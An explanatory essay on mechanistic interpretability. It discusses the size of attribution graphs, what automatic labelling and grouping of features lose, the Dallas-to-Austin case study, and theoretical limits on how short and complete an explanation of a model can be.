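*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) presents attribution graphs for FLUX.1, a model that generates images from text. Each graph explains why one feature is active at one point in the process. The table gives the median sizes of 86 graphs, grouped by whether the feature belongs to the part of the model that handles the image or the part that handles the text.

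| | Image features | Text features |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes at first | 10,356 | 4,092 |
| Nodes after merging positions | 900 | 1,010 |
| Nodes after pruning | 310 | 493 |
| Edges at first | 1,442,714 | 1,302,581 |
| Edges after pruning | 16,297 | 61,240 |

Mazur and colleagues call the pruned graphs "a small interpretable size", but Ameisen and colleagues used almost the same numbers, hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, as an example of too much information. A graph with 493 nodes and 61,240 edges has an average of 124 edges per node, so it is hard to see how anyone could read all of it. Mazur and colleagues themselves looked at only 50 to 100 nodes in each graph, which is at most a third of a typical image graph and a fifth of a typical text graph.

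Their description is easier to defend if "interpretable" means that a researcher can find something useful in the graph, as they did. FLUX.1 often made a red stop sign when asked for a white one. Suppressing the feature for red usually didn't fix this, but suppressing it together with three other features from its graph usually did. But then the relevant size is the number of nodes a researcher has to look at before finding those three, and the total number of nodes doesn't measure that.

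Pruning to a fixed level of accuracy doesn't control a graph's size either. Mazur and colleagues kept 80% of the influence in both kinds of graph. The text graphs had fewer nodes than the other kind before pruning but more afterward, because their influence was spread more evenly. A researcher who needs a graph of 50 nodes would have to fix that number and accept the resulting accuracy.

Mazur and colleagues tested how much accuracy extra nodes would add. On 30 test features, they built one set of graphs with a small computing budget and another with three times that budget. The average pruned graph grew from 317 nodes to 652, while the correlation between its edges and the effects of real interventions rose only from 0.66 to 0.69. They chose a budget in between. Comparing budgets is a sensible way to avoid adding nodes that barely improve accuracy, but it can't show that people can read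 the resulting graph.

A graph of several hundred nodes can also leave a lot unexplained. In the pruned graphs for image features, feature nodes accounted for only 46% of what activated the target, and error nodes accounted for another 30%. A smaller graph would be easier to read, but errors and gaps would make up more of the explanation.

### Have these measures been tested on readers?

Gao and colleagues admit that circuit size is "only a proxy for interpretability". They checked it by interpreting three circuits themselves, after choosing tasks that looked simple. Korznikov and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o-mini describe individual neurons, then tested whether it could use the descriptions to predict when the neurons would be active. Mazur and colleagues recruited people to judge the images produced by their interventions, but not to read the graphs. These checks suggest that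 the people who made the explanations could understand some of them, but they don't show that an explanation with half as many edges is easier for anyone else to understand.

An explanation's readability may not follow directly from its size. Gao and colleagues spent about a working day on each of their three circuits, including the one with 9 edges. That is several times the one to two hours that Patel and colleagues cite for annotating a whole attribution graph. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the day included removing unnecessary nodes and running experiments to confirm what the remaining nodes did. But it suggests that finding out what the parts of an explanation mean, and whether it is true, can take much longer than reading it.

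Counting every node or edge equally is probably wrong too. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, which used explanations about fictional aliens, adding a new concept to an explanation slowed people down about as much as adding five or six lines. If the same is true of graphs, a graph with 50 nodes about ten familiar subjects should be easier to follow than one with 30 nodes that each stand for something new.

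These measures are all functionally grounded, in Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, so researchers should check them in experiments with people. They could start with Ameisen and colleagues' acronym prompt, which already has graphs with 27, 55, 137 and 236 nodes. Researchers could give each graph to a different group of people, set a time limit, and ask what the model would output if someone switched off a particular feature. If the group with 55 nodes did best, that would support the default threshold, at least for this kind of question. If the group with 27 nodes did just as well, the extra 28 nodes would be hard to justify for these readers, even though they raise the completeness score from 0.58 to 0.70.

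## What is lost when a large explanation is condensed?

Most people see a pruned attribution graph, which has hundreds of nodes, only as a diagram with about ten boxes and a paragraph that explains it. Someone had to decide which nodes to put in each box, what to call the box and which arrows to draw. Those decisions remove detail that a reader can't recover from the diagram.

### From Dallas to Austin

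One such diagram has become a standard test case. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first works out that the state is Texas or has memorised the answer.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, made a graph for nearly the same prompt with a smaller model, Google's Gemma 2. After they dropped the least influential features, 1,182 remained. A hand-made summary on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, keeps 21 features in five groups. Only 30% of the influence from the prompt to the answer passes through those 21.

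An analyst starts by labelling features. Ameisen and colleagues do this by checking which texts activate a feature and which words it makes more likely. Features near the prompt or the output, such as one that responds to "Dallas" or one that promotes "Austin", are fairly easy to label. Features in between are harder, and the researchers made mistakes even in arithmetic, where they could check a feature on every two-digit sum. They had thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

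A label also leaves out whatever seems irrelevant to the prompt. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to text about law and government in Texas. Calling it "Texas" does no harm here, but it could mislead someone who saw the same label in a graph about a legal question.

The analyst then merges features that do similar work on this prompt into a supernode, a group with one label that the diagram treats as a single node. In a prompt about an acronym, for example, Ameisen and colleagues merged three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter mattered. They have no fixed rule for grouping features, and use the texts that activate them, the words they promote, or their links, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They tried several clustering programs, but none produced all the groups they needed.

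Grouping features can hide opposing effects. If three Texas features have links of +4, +3 and −2 to the group that promotes "Austin", the diagram shows only a single arrow of +5. Ameisen and colleagues try to avoid this by grouping features whose effects have the same sign. But a short account of how the model finds the capital would still leave out a late feature that Lindsey and colleagues found in the Dallas graph. This feature makes the model less likely to say "Austin" just when it is about to, and they aren't sure what it is for.

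Condensing the graph also means choosing which arrows to draw. In the finished diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", "capital" leads to "say a capital", and both routes lead to "say Austin". The graph also contains direct links from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, which look like a memorised shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues mention the shortcut, but retelling the result as "the model first thinks of Texas" leaves it out.

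Finally, the researchers tested the groups by changing them in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" features became less active, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital. When they replaced the activity of the "Texas" group with that of "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

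These tests are good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step about the state, especially because the researchers fixed their groups and labels before running them. The tests are much weaker evidence for the details. Ameisen and colleagues call their validation "very coarse" because they usually change a whole group at once, check only the direction of the effect, and report the layer where the effect is largest. Some of the internal effects, though not the effects on the model's answer, also agree with the graph automatically because of how the method holds activity constant.

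Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that analyzing prompts of only tens of words takes "a few hours of human effort". Lindsey and colleagues add that a trained analyst can sometimes spot the main mechanism within ten minutes, though the overall picture takes longer. Nobody could check many thousands of outputs at that rate, so researchers have tried to automate each step.

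### One model writes the label, another tests it

Labelling came first. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. Their method needs two roles, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, and many others describe with the word "explainer" for the first of them:

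1. The explainer, a language model, reads texts marked with the neuron's activity at each token and writes a short label.
2. The simulator, also a language model, reads the label and some text without the activity, and predicts how active the neuron is at each token.
3. A program compares the predictions with the real activity. The closer they are, the higher the label's score.

The score depends heavily on the texts. Suppose the "references to coffee" feature that also responded to "coffin" has an activity of 9 on "coffee shop", 8 on "black coffee", and 0 on "green tea" and "train". A simulator given the label predicts 10, 10, 0 and 0, which has a correlation of 0.997 with the real activity. Adding "coffin", where the real activity is 7 and the simulator predicts 0, lowers the correlation to 0.76, even though the label is equally wrong in both cases.

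According to OpenAI, the vast majority of the GPT-2 labels scored poorly even on their own test, and GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. Just over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the top 0.6% of labels and found that they were much less accurate than their scores implied. When a label implied that a neuron would be active, it was active 64% of the time, and the labels predicted only half of the cases in which neurons were active. The paper also found no evidence that the neurons had the causal role their labels implied.

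Explainers have improved greatly since GPT-4, but some limits come from the method's design. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. A label based on where the neuron is active fits both functions, so it would get the same score from the simulator either way.

### How ADAG condenses a graph

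In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process of turning a graph into a diagram. The nodes in their graphs are neurons of Llama 3.1, and the researchers try to capture both where each neuron is active and how it affects the output.

They start by computing an attribution profile for each neuron on each prompt. It has an entry for every input token $x_i$ and every likely next token $j$:

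$$\text{input}_i=x_i\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i},\qquad \text{output}_j=m\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m}.$$

Here $m$ is the neuron's activity and $y_j$ is the model's score for the next token $j$. Each derivative measures how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly. If $m$ is 2.0, and raising it by one unit would raise the score for "Austin" by 0.3 and lower the score for "Dallas" by 0.1, then the neuron contributes +0.6 to "Austin" and −0.2 to "Dallas".

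Input profiles matter because a neuron can depend on words far from where it is active. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens could account for a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. An analyst who looks only at nearby text will miss much of what drives neurons in later layers.

ADAG then compares every pair of neurons. It measures how similar their input profiles are ($s_{\text{in}}$) and how similar their output profiles are ($s_{\text{out}}$), sets negative values to zero, and combines the two:

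$$S=\frac{2\,s_{\text{in}}\,s_{\text{out}}}{s_{\text{in}}+s_{\text{out}}}.$$

This formula weights the lower similarity more heavily than an ordinary average does. Two neurons with similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 get 0.45 instead of 0.60. If both neurons respond to "Dallas" but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, $s_{\text{out}}$ is negative and $S$ is zero. A clustering program then puts neurons with high similarity into the same supernode.

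The formula largely solves the problem of groups hiding opposite effects. With 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10% to 23% for standard clustering methods. But ADAG's groups are far from distinct. They scored 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how much closer neurons are to their own group than to the nearest other group. The diagram's boxes therefore suggest sharp boundaries that the model apparently lacks. A person also has to choose the number of groups.

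ADAG describes a group of neurons by first averaging their profiles. One explainer describes the inputs that drive the group, and another describes the group's effects on the output. Simulators predict the profiles from these descriptions, and ADAG keeps the input description and the output description whose predictions correlate best with the real values. Another language model then shortens the two into a name of a few words.

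Arora and colleagues compared the automatic descriptions with a human expert's, using eight groups that researchers had already assembled by hand for the Dallas prompt. The simulators scored both sets of descriptions.

| Group | Inputs, human | Inputs, automatic | Outputs, human | Outputs, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.784 | 0.941 | 0.610 | 0.946 |
| state | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
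| say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Average of all eight | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

Arora and colleagues conclude that the automatic descriptions are about as good as the expert's for inputs and much better for outputs. The comparison favours the program, though, because each automatic description is the best of 20 attempts, selected using the same score that appears in the table. In another of their experiments, increasing the number of attempts from five to 20 substantially raised the scores for inputs. An expert who could submit 20 descriptions and keep the best would presumably have done better too.

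### Can a person use a label that a model can use?

The larger problem is that language models did the scoring. A simulator is given one description at a time, next to the text it has to predict, and it doesn't get tired or confused. A person reading a graph has to remember what many groups mean and follow the links between them. A long description full of special cases might raise the simulator's score while making the graph harder for a person to follow.

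ADAG keeps whichever candidate description scores best, and some of the descriptions it keeps are barely readable. The description for the inputs of the "Dallas Texas" group lists "hard drinks" and "visited" as examples of locations. Another begins with the non-word "mustacheardownloader". A simulator can apparently ignore some nonsense, so nothing in the procedure removes it.

The short names look much better, but nobody scored them. The scores are for the long descriptions, while a reader of the diagram sees the names. In Arora and colleagues' own lists, what appears to be the same group, number 39, is called "small state names" in one and "Delaware Wyoming" in the other. Someone who read only one name would have quite a different idea of the group from someone who read only the other.

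A group's name can even suggest the wrong effect. Arora and colleagues also used ADAG to study a prompt that led Llama 3.1 to give harmful medical advice in 28% of its answers. In the prompt, a user complains about "ridiculous" advice, has five pills left over and can't remember which to take. The model may recommend taking all five. The table shows how often it gave harmful advice when the researchers switched a group off or doubled its activity.

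| Name of the group | Switched off | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The group named "pills safety redirect" does what its name implies, and finding it is a success for the method. But switching off "medication safety deflection", which sounds like a safeguard, eliminated the harmful answers, while switching off "unsafe pill advice framing", which sounds like a cause of harmful answers, doubled them. An engineer who relied on the names would have switched off the wrong group. Some of these effects may come from disturbing the model in general, but the engineer couldn't have learned that from the names either.

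Language models have some use as test readers because they can judge whether a description is correct about as well as people can, at least in simple cases. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had people and models compare descriptions of circuit parts with the known truth. Agreement between them was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But judging a description against a known answer is a very different task from using it to follow a graph.

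*Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a method for Neuronpedia that produces shorter feature labels, written with readers in mind. It instructs the labelling model to leave out padding and gives it the words that a feature promotes. In one case, the method replaced a 23-word description with "sounds". For a feature that was active just before the number 8, it replaced an older method's label, "citation numbers", with "say 8", which is both shorter and more accurate. Lin warns that the method may miss subtle patterns that extend over longer texts, but had not yet found an example.

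### Grouping by rules

Birardi and Paulo's method, probe prompting, relies less on language models. A language model writes four or five short prompts related to the original one, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". The researchers measure each feature's activity on all of them and apply fixed rules to the results. A feature that is always most active on "Texas" is named "Texas". One that is most active on small words such as "is" or "the" just before "capital" is named "Say (capital)", unless it is in an early layer. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

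The extra prompts are useful because one prompt can be misleading. On the original prompt, one feature was active on "is" and could have been a detector for that word. On the other prompts, it was active on "is", "the" and "as", but always just before "capital", so it probably promotes the word "capital".

For the Dallas prompt, the method put 458 of the 1,182 features into eight groups and left out the rest. Birardi and Paulo then tried to change the model's answer to "Austin" in prompts about the 49 other states, by suppressing each state's groups and strengthening those for Texas. This worked for 40 states, and for 38 when they used the human analyst's groups for Texas. Strengthening the most influential features regardless of their labels worked for at most six, and random features never worked. So the labels identify features that steer the model towards the right place, which ADAG's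 correlation scores alone can't show.

The figure of 40 out of 49 is higher than single attempts would produce. Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups for each pair of states, searched for a strength that worked, and counted a success if any attempt succeeded. They gave the random features the same advantage, so the comparison is fair. The human analyst's result is also partly automatic, because nobody had grouped features by hand for the other 49 states. In other subjects, the method changed the answer in 78% of attempts for book authors, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters.

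Probe prompting's groups are easier to trace than ADAG's. Anyone checking a group can look up which rule put a feature there and change the rule, while ADAG's clusters come from thousands of similarities at once. The explicit rules still involve judgement, because Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds on a few trial graphs and did not test how much slightly different thresholds would change the groups. The names are also limited to single words from the prompts, which suits state capitals better than it would suit a feature for sarcasm.

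### Letting the reader ask

Researchers can keep the whole graph and let readers decide what to look at, instead of choosing one summary in advance. Lindsey and colleagues found their raw graphs "not particularly useful" without an interactive viewer, and they count the viewer among their most important contributions. Anthropic (2025) later released the graph-making software publicly, with a viewer on Neuronpedia. According to Lin, a user can enter any prompt, get a graph within seconds, click on a feature to see texts that activate it, and save a group of features for others to inspect. Users had made almost 5,000 graphs by June 2025.

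A graph viewer discards much less than a diagram, but readers have to do the work that the analyst would otherwise have done. Lindsey and colleagues say that their viewer takes some time to learn, and they present all their main results as simplified diagrams so that readers don't have to use it. Two readers can also group the same graph's nodes differently and reach different explanations.

Other systems answer questions in words. Arora and colleagues mention predictive concept decoders and activation oracles, which are language models trained to translate another model's activations into text. An engineer could ask such a system whether the activations contain anything about Texas, without looking at a graph. This is probably the most manageable form of explanation for someone with a specific question, and it could give them relevant information, which no general summary is guaranteed to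 do.

Omissions are hardest to notice when an explanation is condensed into answers to a reader's questions. A diagram shows everyone the same boxes, so a critic can point out that one is missing. An answer covers only what the reader asked about, so an engineer who asks about the Texas step won't learn that the model also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin. The answer may also be false, as Anthropic's text explanations sometimes are. A cautious user would want to see the features or activations behind each answer, and would then have to read the material that the answer was meant to condense.

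### Checking a summary when nobody can read the source

A reader who doubts an ordinary summary can check it against the original, but nobody can realistically check 1,182 features and all the links between them. Automatic grouping makes the problem worse because the number of groups no longer reflects how many features they contain. The hand-made groups for the Dallas prompt contain about four features each, which a patient reader could inspect, while the automatic ones contain an average of 57.

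Comparing automatic summaries with those of experts is less reliable than it seems. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that ran its own experiments on circuit parts, and compared its descriptions with six published analyses. The agent seemed competitive with the experts, but some of the published descriptions were doubtful. For example, one attention head was thought to attend to the previous token, but it attended most to that token in only 42% of cases. Claude also showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses. Newer models may likewise have memorised the Dallas example, since it could have been in their training data.

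Khan and colleagues avoided both problems by using 84 small networks whose circuits follow known programs. An agent examined each part, guessed its function, tested the guess by intervening, and revised it if the test failed. With the best language model for each measure, the agent put 79% of the parts in the right one of five categories and correctly described what the whole circuit does in 83% of cases. But its detailed descriptions of the parts scored at most 0.59 out of 1. So a summary of the whole can be correct even when the descriptions it is based on are partly wrong. The circuits averaged only two parts, and errors could easily be more common in larger ones.

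Tests with known circuits can show how reliable a summarising method is in general, but a reader also needs to know whether a particular summary is right. There are three partial remedies.

The most convincing check of a summary is to derive a prediction from it and test that prediction by intervention. Such a test would have exposed the two misleading names in the medical example, but it is much better at refuting a summary than at confirming one. The automatic groups of features for Texas differ greatly in size from the human analyst's, yet swapping states worked about equally well with both. The test therefore doesn't show which grouping describes the model better, or whether the features that both left out matter.

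Spot checks, in which someone draws features at random from a group and reads the texts that activate them, can find errors that such tests miss. The sample has to be fairly large. If six of the 57 features in a group don't belong there, a random check of ten will miss all six about 30% of the time. It also helps to draw some features from outside the groups, because inspecting the "Texas" group can't reveal a feature that the analyst wrongly discarded.

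The last remedy is to publish the explanation at several linked levels of detail. A reader could start with the sentence "The model finds the state and then its capital", open it to see the boxes, open "Texas" to see its features, and open a feature to see its texts. People were willing to read more about a model's training data when they could open the details step by step, and the same may be true of graphs. But readers will mostly open the boxes that look suspicious, and a wrong label often looks fine. The interface could therefore mark the boxes whose predictions failed and suggest a few others at random to check.

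## Can any short explanation of a capable model be complete?

A diagram with ten boxes leaves out most of the graph behind it. A better method might leave out less, but there is a limit. Suzuki and Wang (2026) proved in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that four things can't all be true at once: the AI works on a complex task, it does the task well, its explanation is completely faithful, and a person can understand the explanation.

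An explanation is completely faithful only if a fixed program can use it to calculate, to any desired precision, the probability that the model gives to any possible output. The three rules for the film network fail because they match only 94 of 100 verdicts, but they would fail even if they matched every verdict and got the scores slightly wrong. The requirement concerns only outputs, but Suzuki and Wang point out that one can count a network's activations as part of its output, and the theorem then also covers explanations of its inner workings.

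### The theorem

The theorem relates the length of an explanation to two other quantities. One is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the right answer. Suzuki and Wang define it as 1 divided by the probability the model gives that answer. If the probability is 1/8, the perplexity is 8 and the log perplexity is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

The other quantity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the answer when given the prompt. If the answer is "01" repeated a million times, its complexity is low, because one line of code can print it. A typical sequence of two million coin tosses has no program much shorter than the sequence itself.

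Let $Q(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$, and let $C(y\mid x)$ be the answer's Kolmogorov complexity. Let $\ell$ be the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to $x$. Then

$$-\log_2 Q(y\mid x)+\ell+2\log_2(\ell+1)\;\ge\;C(y\mid x)+c,$$

where $c$ is a constant that does not depend on the model, the prompt or the answer. The logarithm of $\ell$ hardly matters, since it adds only 40 bits for an explanation of a million bits. The same inequality holds on average over all prompts and their right answers. So if the right answers are complex and the model predicts them well, the explanation has to be long.

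The proof uses the explanation to compress the answer. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate the probability of every possible answer. They can then lay the answers side by side on a line from 0 to 1, give each a stretch as long as its probability, and identify an answer by naming a point in its stretch. An answer with a probability of 1/8 takes up an eighth of the line, so naming a point in it takes about three binary digits, plus a few more to make the code work. In general, an answer with probability $Q$ takes about $-\log_2 Q$ digits.

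So a program can print the answer if it contains the explanation, these digits and instructions for decoding them. Such a program can't be shorter than the shortest one that does so, which gives the inequality. The logarithm of $\ell$ covers the bits that mark where the explanation ends, and $c$ covers the decoding instructions.

### A hotel with 1,000 door codes

Suppose a hotel has 1,000 rooms, each with a random four-digit door code, and a model has to answer the prompt "List all the codes". Specifying one of the possible lists takes about 13,288 bits. Fewer than one list in 100,000 can be produced by a program more than 20 bits shorter than that, so the hotel's list almost certainly can't be.

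| What the model knows | Log perplexity | Shortest complete explanation, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it treats all codes as equally likely | 13,288 bits | a few words |
| The first two digits of each code | 6,644 bits | 6,644 bits |
| Every code | 0 bits | 13,288 bits |

Every improvement in the model's predictions lengthens its explanation by the same amount. If each room's code were its room number multiplied by seven, a perfect model could have a one-line explanation, because the correct codes would then follow a simple rule.

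### Seven years of reading

The theorem limits how short an explanation can be, not how clear. Suzuki and Wang use shortness as a stand-in for interpretability because nobody can understand an explanation that is too long to read or remember. A language model's weights and code are a completely faithful explanation of it. The weights of a small model, with 7 billion of them stored at 4 bits each, take up 28 billion bits. People read English nonfiction at about 238 words per minute, or roughly 4 billion bits in a year without sleep, so reading the weights would take seven years. Remembering them would be harder still, since the world record for memorising the digits of pi is 70,000, or about 233,000 bits.

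This arithmetic shows that the weights are unreadable, but a much shorter complete explanation might exist. To rule that out, researchers would need to know the complexity of the right answers, and Suzuki and Wang see little hope of calculating it for any real task. They argue instead that a short program that writes well probably doesn't exist, because computers didn't write well until large language models arrived. This is a reasonable hypothesis, as they call it, but the failure to find a short program is only modest evidence that none exists, because people can't search through all possible programs.

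### How long does the explanation have to be?

For a single prompt, the theorem can't require an explanation much longer than the model's answer. A program can print any answer by containing its text, so an answer's complexity is never much more than its length. If a chatbot replies with 300 words, the required explanation is not much more than 300 words, which anyone can read.

An explanation becomes too long to read only when it has to cover many answers. The theorem applies to this case if we treat a million prompts as one long prompt with one long answer. Each fact stored in the model that doesn't follow from the others then makes the explanation longer. Ten million unrelated facts of 20 bits each would require 200 million bits, or about 18 days of nonstop reading.

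Some complex answers need only short explanations. If the task is to predict 1,000 coin tosses, the best possible model gives each side a probability of one half. Its log perplexity is 1,000 bits, and a complete explanation of it takes one sentence. Written language is partly like this. A chatbot could word most replies in thousands of ways, so even an excellent model gives any particular wording a tiny probability. Suzuki and Wang proved that perplexity doesn't always account for nearly all of the complexity. Their example, much like the hotel, is a task with a single right answer that no program can compress. The theorem doesn't settle how much of language resembles door codes and how much resembles coin tosses.

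The constant $c$ also depends on the program that interprets explanations, which can itself contain knowledge. If the program contained the hotel's list, "the codes on your list" would be a complete explanation. The inequality would still hold, but $c$ would be thousands of bits lower. What human readers already know has the same effect.

Even a long explanation can be easy to use. The hotel manager's explanation could read "The model looks up each code in the following list", followed by 4,000 digits. The manager would fully understand the model and could check any room in seconds without reading the rest, much as someone can follow one short path through Lipton's enormous decision tree. Suzuki and Wang discuss explanations that are long but regular, and correctly point out that these always have a short equivalent. The list of codes is not regular, but the manager can still use it easily.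 So an explanation must be short for someone to read it to the end, but people can sometimes understand a model from a long one. This is true only when the long part consists of separate entries, and doesn't extend to a model in which millions of weights interact to produce each answer.

### Is anything less than complete good enough?

The theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, and Suzuki and Wang leave nearly faithful ones to future work. Another of their results suggests that a nearly faithful explanation can be far shorter than a completely faithful one. They considered measuring a task's complexity by the rule that generates its right answers, instead of by the answers themselves, but proved that moving a tiny amount of probability from one output to another can make such a rule arbitrarily complex. A simple model that ignores the change still predicts almost perfectly,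 and it has a short explanation.

Few readers need a complete explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the right level of precision depends on what someone wants to do. Making a crude change to a model's behaviour requires much less precision than guaranteeing its safety, and a maximally precise explanation would include a lot of noise. Suzuki and Wang similarly recommend that researchers explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its application, and that regulators assume every explanation is incomplete. Where a simpler model is good enough, people can use it instead and explain it completely.

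### A paragraph for a terabyte

Hendrycks and Hiscott make the argument about length without a theorem in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They note that the weights of advanced models take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp should ideally fit into a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation would have to compress the model by a factor of at least a billion. If that were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably be made far smaller. They quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago.

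A short explanation of a model probably doesn't imply that a small model could do the same job, because the explanation doesn't have to do the job itself. "The model finds the state and then its capital" is short because the reader already knows the capitals or can look them up. A program that did the same job would have to contain all fifty capitals.

Hendrycks and Hiscott are more convincing when they raise the familiar worry that a short explanation leaves out rare but dangerous cases. They add that much of a model's complexity exists to handle such cases, because no simple rule covers them. They also cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that explaining things encourages learners to look for general patterns and can make them overlook exceptions. If so, a reader may not notice what a short explanation has left out.

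This is mainly an objection to building explanations up from neurons and circuits. Hendrycks and Hiscott don't oppose short explanations as such. They point out that meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the atmosphere. A short weather forecast is useful even though it is very incomplete. For neural networks, Hendrycks and Hiscott favour studying patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can also use to change a model's behaviour.

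### A manual as long as the model

*Sparsify* (Sharkey, 2024) is a research agenda for mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings. It aims for the best trade-off between a description's accuracy and its length. One commenter replied that a full explanation of a network probably can't be much shorter than the network. A 10-terabyte model would need a "model manual" of about 10 terabytes, as long as ten million copies of *Moby-Dick*. Using human concepts might shorten the manual by a factor of 100, to the length of 100,000 copies.

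Sharkey accepted the estimate but said that AIs could do most of the work, and that different uses require different amounts of the manual. Checking a model for deception might require explaining only 0.0001% of the network, whereas methods that still work after further training might require explaining almost all of it. At the commenter's rate, 0.0001% comes to ten copies of *Moby-Dick*, or a tenth of one copy if human concepts help as much as the commenter hoped. A person could read that much, but the percentage is a guess, and someone would first have to find the right part of the network and make sure that no deception happens elsewhere.

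Another commenter objected that anyone willing to give up accuracy could get a shorter description by training a smaller model. Sharkey disagreed, because the description has to cover how the network treats a whole dataset. A smaller network that performed equally well would have to pack the same computations into fewer weights, so describing what it does would take about as long. The commenter also said that the shortest program with the same performance probably looks nothing like a neural network. This matters for Suzuki and Wang's theorem too, because the shortest text that reproduces every output might describe an entirely different way of producing them and reveal nothing about how the model works.

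### The case for optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a more hopeful view, which they call the principle of explanatory optimism. The strong version holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligent system, if the system belongs to a class that Ayonrinde and Jaburi have not yet defined. The weak version replaces "everything" with "most". They present the principle as a conjecture and don't argue that it is true, but they do argue that interpretability research can't succeed unless at least the weak version holds.

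Other parts of their paper give some grounds for it. A network generalises when it handles examples it didn't see in training. It can do this only by picking up regularities in the data, and regularities make a shorter description possible. For example, one equation and a starting position are enough to reproduce every observation of an ideal pendulum. Networks trained on randomised data may memorise it, but they never learn to generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also cite networks in which researchers found genuine algorithms, though they accept that other networks may rely on memorised answers or a collection of unreliable shortcuts.

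These grounds support the claim that a network which generalises has structure, but not that the structure is small enough for a person to understand. A model's weights are already a compressed form of what it learned. One comment on *Sparsify* gives a typical figure of 20 training tokens per weight. At that ratio, a model with 7 billion weights would learn from 140 billion tokens, and storing its weights in 28 billion bits would take a fifth of a bit per token. Even with such impressive compression, the weights would take seven years to read.

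Ayonrinde and Jaburi also compare minds to computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so perhaps any sufficiently capable mind can understand any other of the same class, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. The physicist David Deutsch holds a similar view. But this comparison leaves out speed. A person with enough paper could simulate a language model by hand, but computing even the first word would take longer than a lifetime. Likewise, an explanation isn't manageable if a person would need unlimited time to follow it.

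Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry most that a model may use "alien concepts", which people can't grasp even with effort and a good translation. Many of a model's concepts are just unfamiliar, and people could learn them. Nobody knows how many are alien, or how to tell a concept that people can't learn from one that nobody has explained well yet.

Explanatory optimism is compatible with the theorem because even its strong version concerns only what is important, while the theorem concerns every probability of every output. A person could understand everything important about the hotel's model without knowing any of the codes. The optimists and critics such as Hendrycks and Hiscott disagree about how much of what matters lies in the exceptions. Gao and colleagues' sparse models were less capable than ordinary models of the same size, which suggests that the complexity of ordinary models contributes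 to their capability, although making the sparse models larger reduced the gap.

### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

Even if a small, accurate circuit exists, someone has to find it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how much computation this takes for multi-layer perceptrons, a basic kind of network that also forms part of large language models.

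One problem that Adolfi and colleagues studied is finding the smallest set of neurons that, on its own, gives the same output as the whole network for one input. A network with 100 neurons has $2^{100}$ sets of neurons, and testing a billion sets per second would take about 40 trillion years. Some methods are faster than testing every set, but Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size.

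The problem is still hard if the researcher accepts a circuit that is only nearly the smallest. No fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or one that is proportionally as close to the smallest size as the researcher wants. Keeping the network shallow doesn't help either. Even counting the circuits that would work is intractable.

Finding a small circuit that works for all inputs is harder still. A researcher can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it, but checking it on all inputs requires ruling out a mistake on every one. The loan network has only 4,096 possible inputs, but a network that takes 100 yes/no values has $2^{100}$. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty helps to explain why circuits that pass tests on a dataset are often unfaithful outside it.

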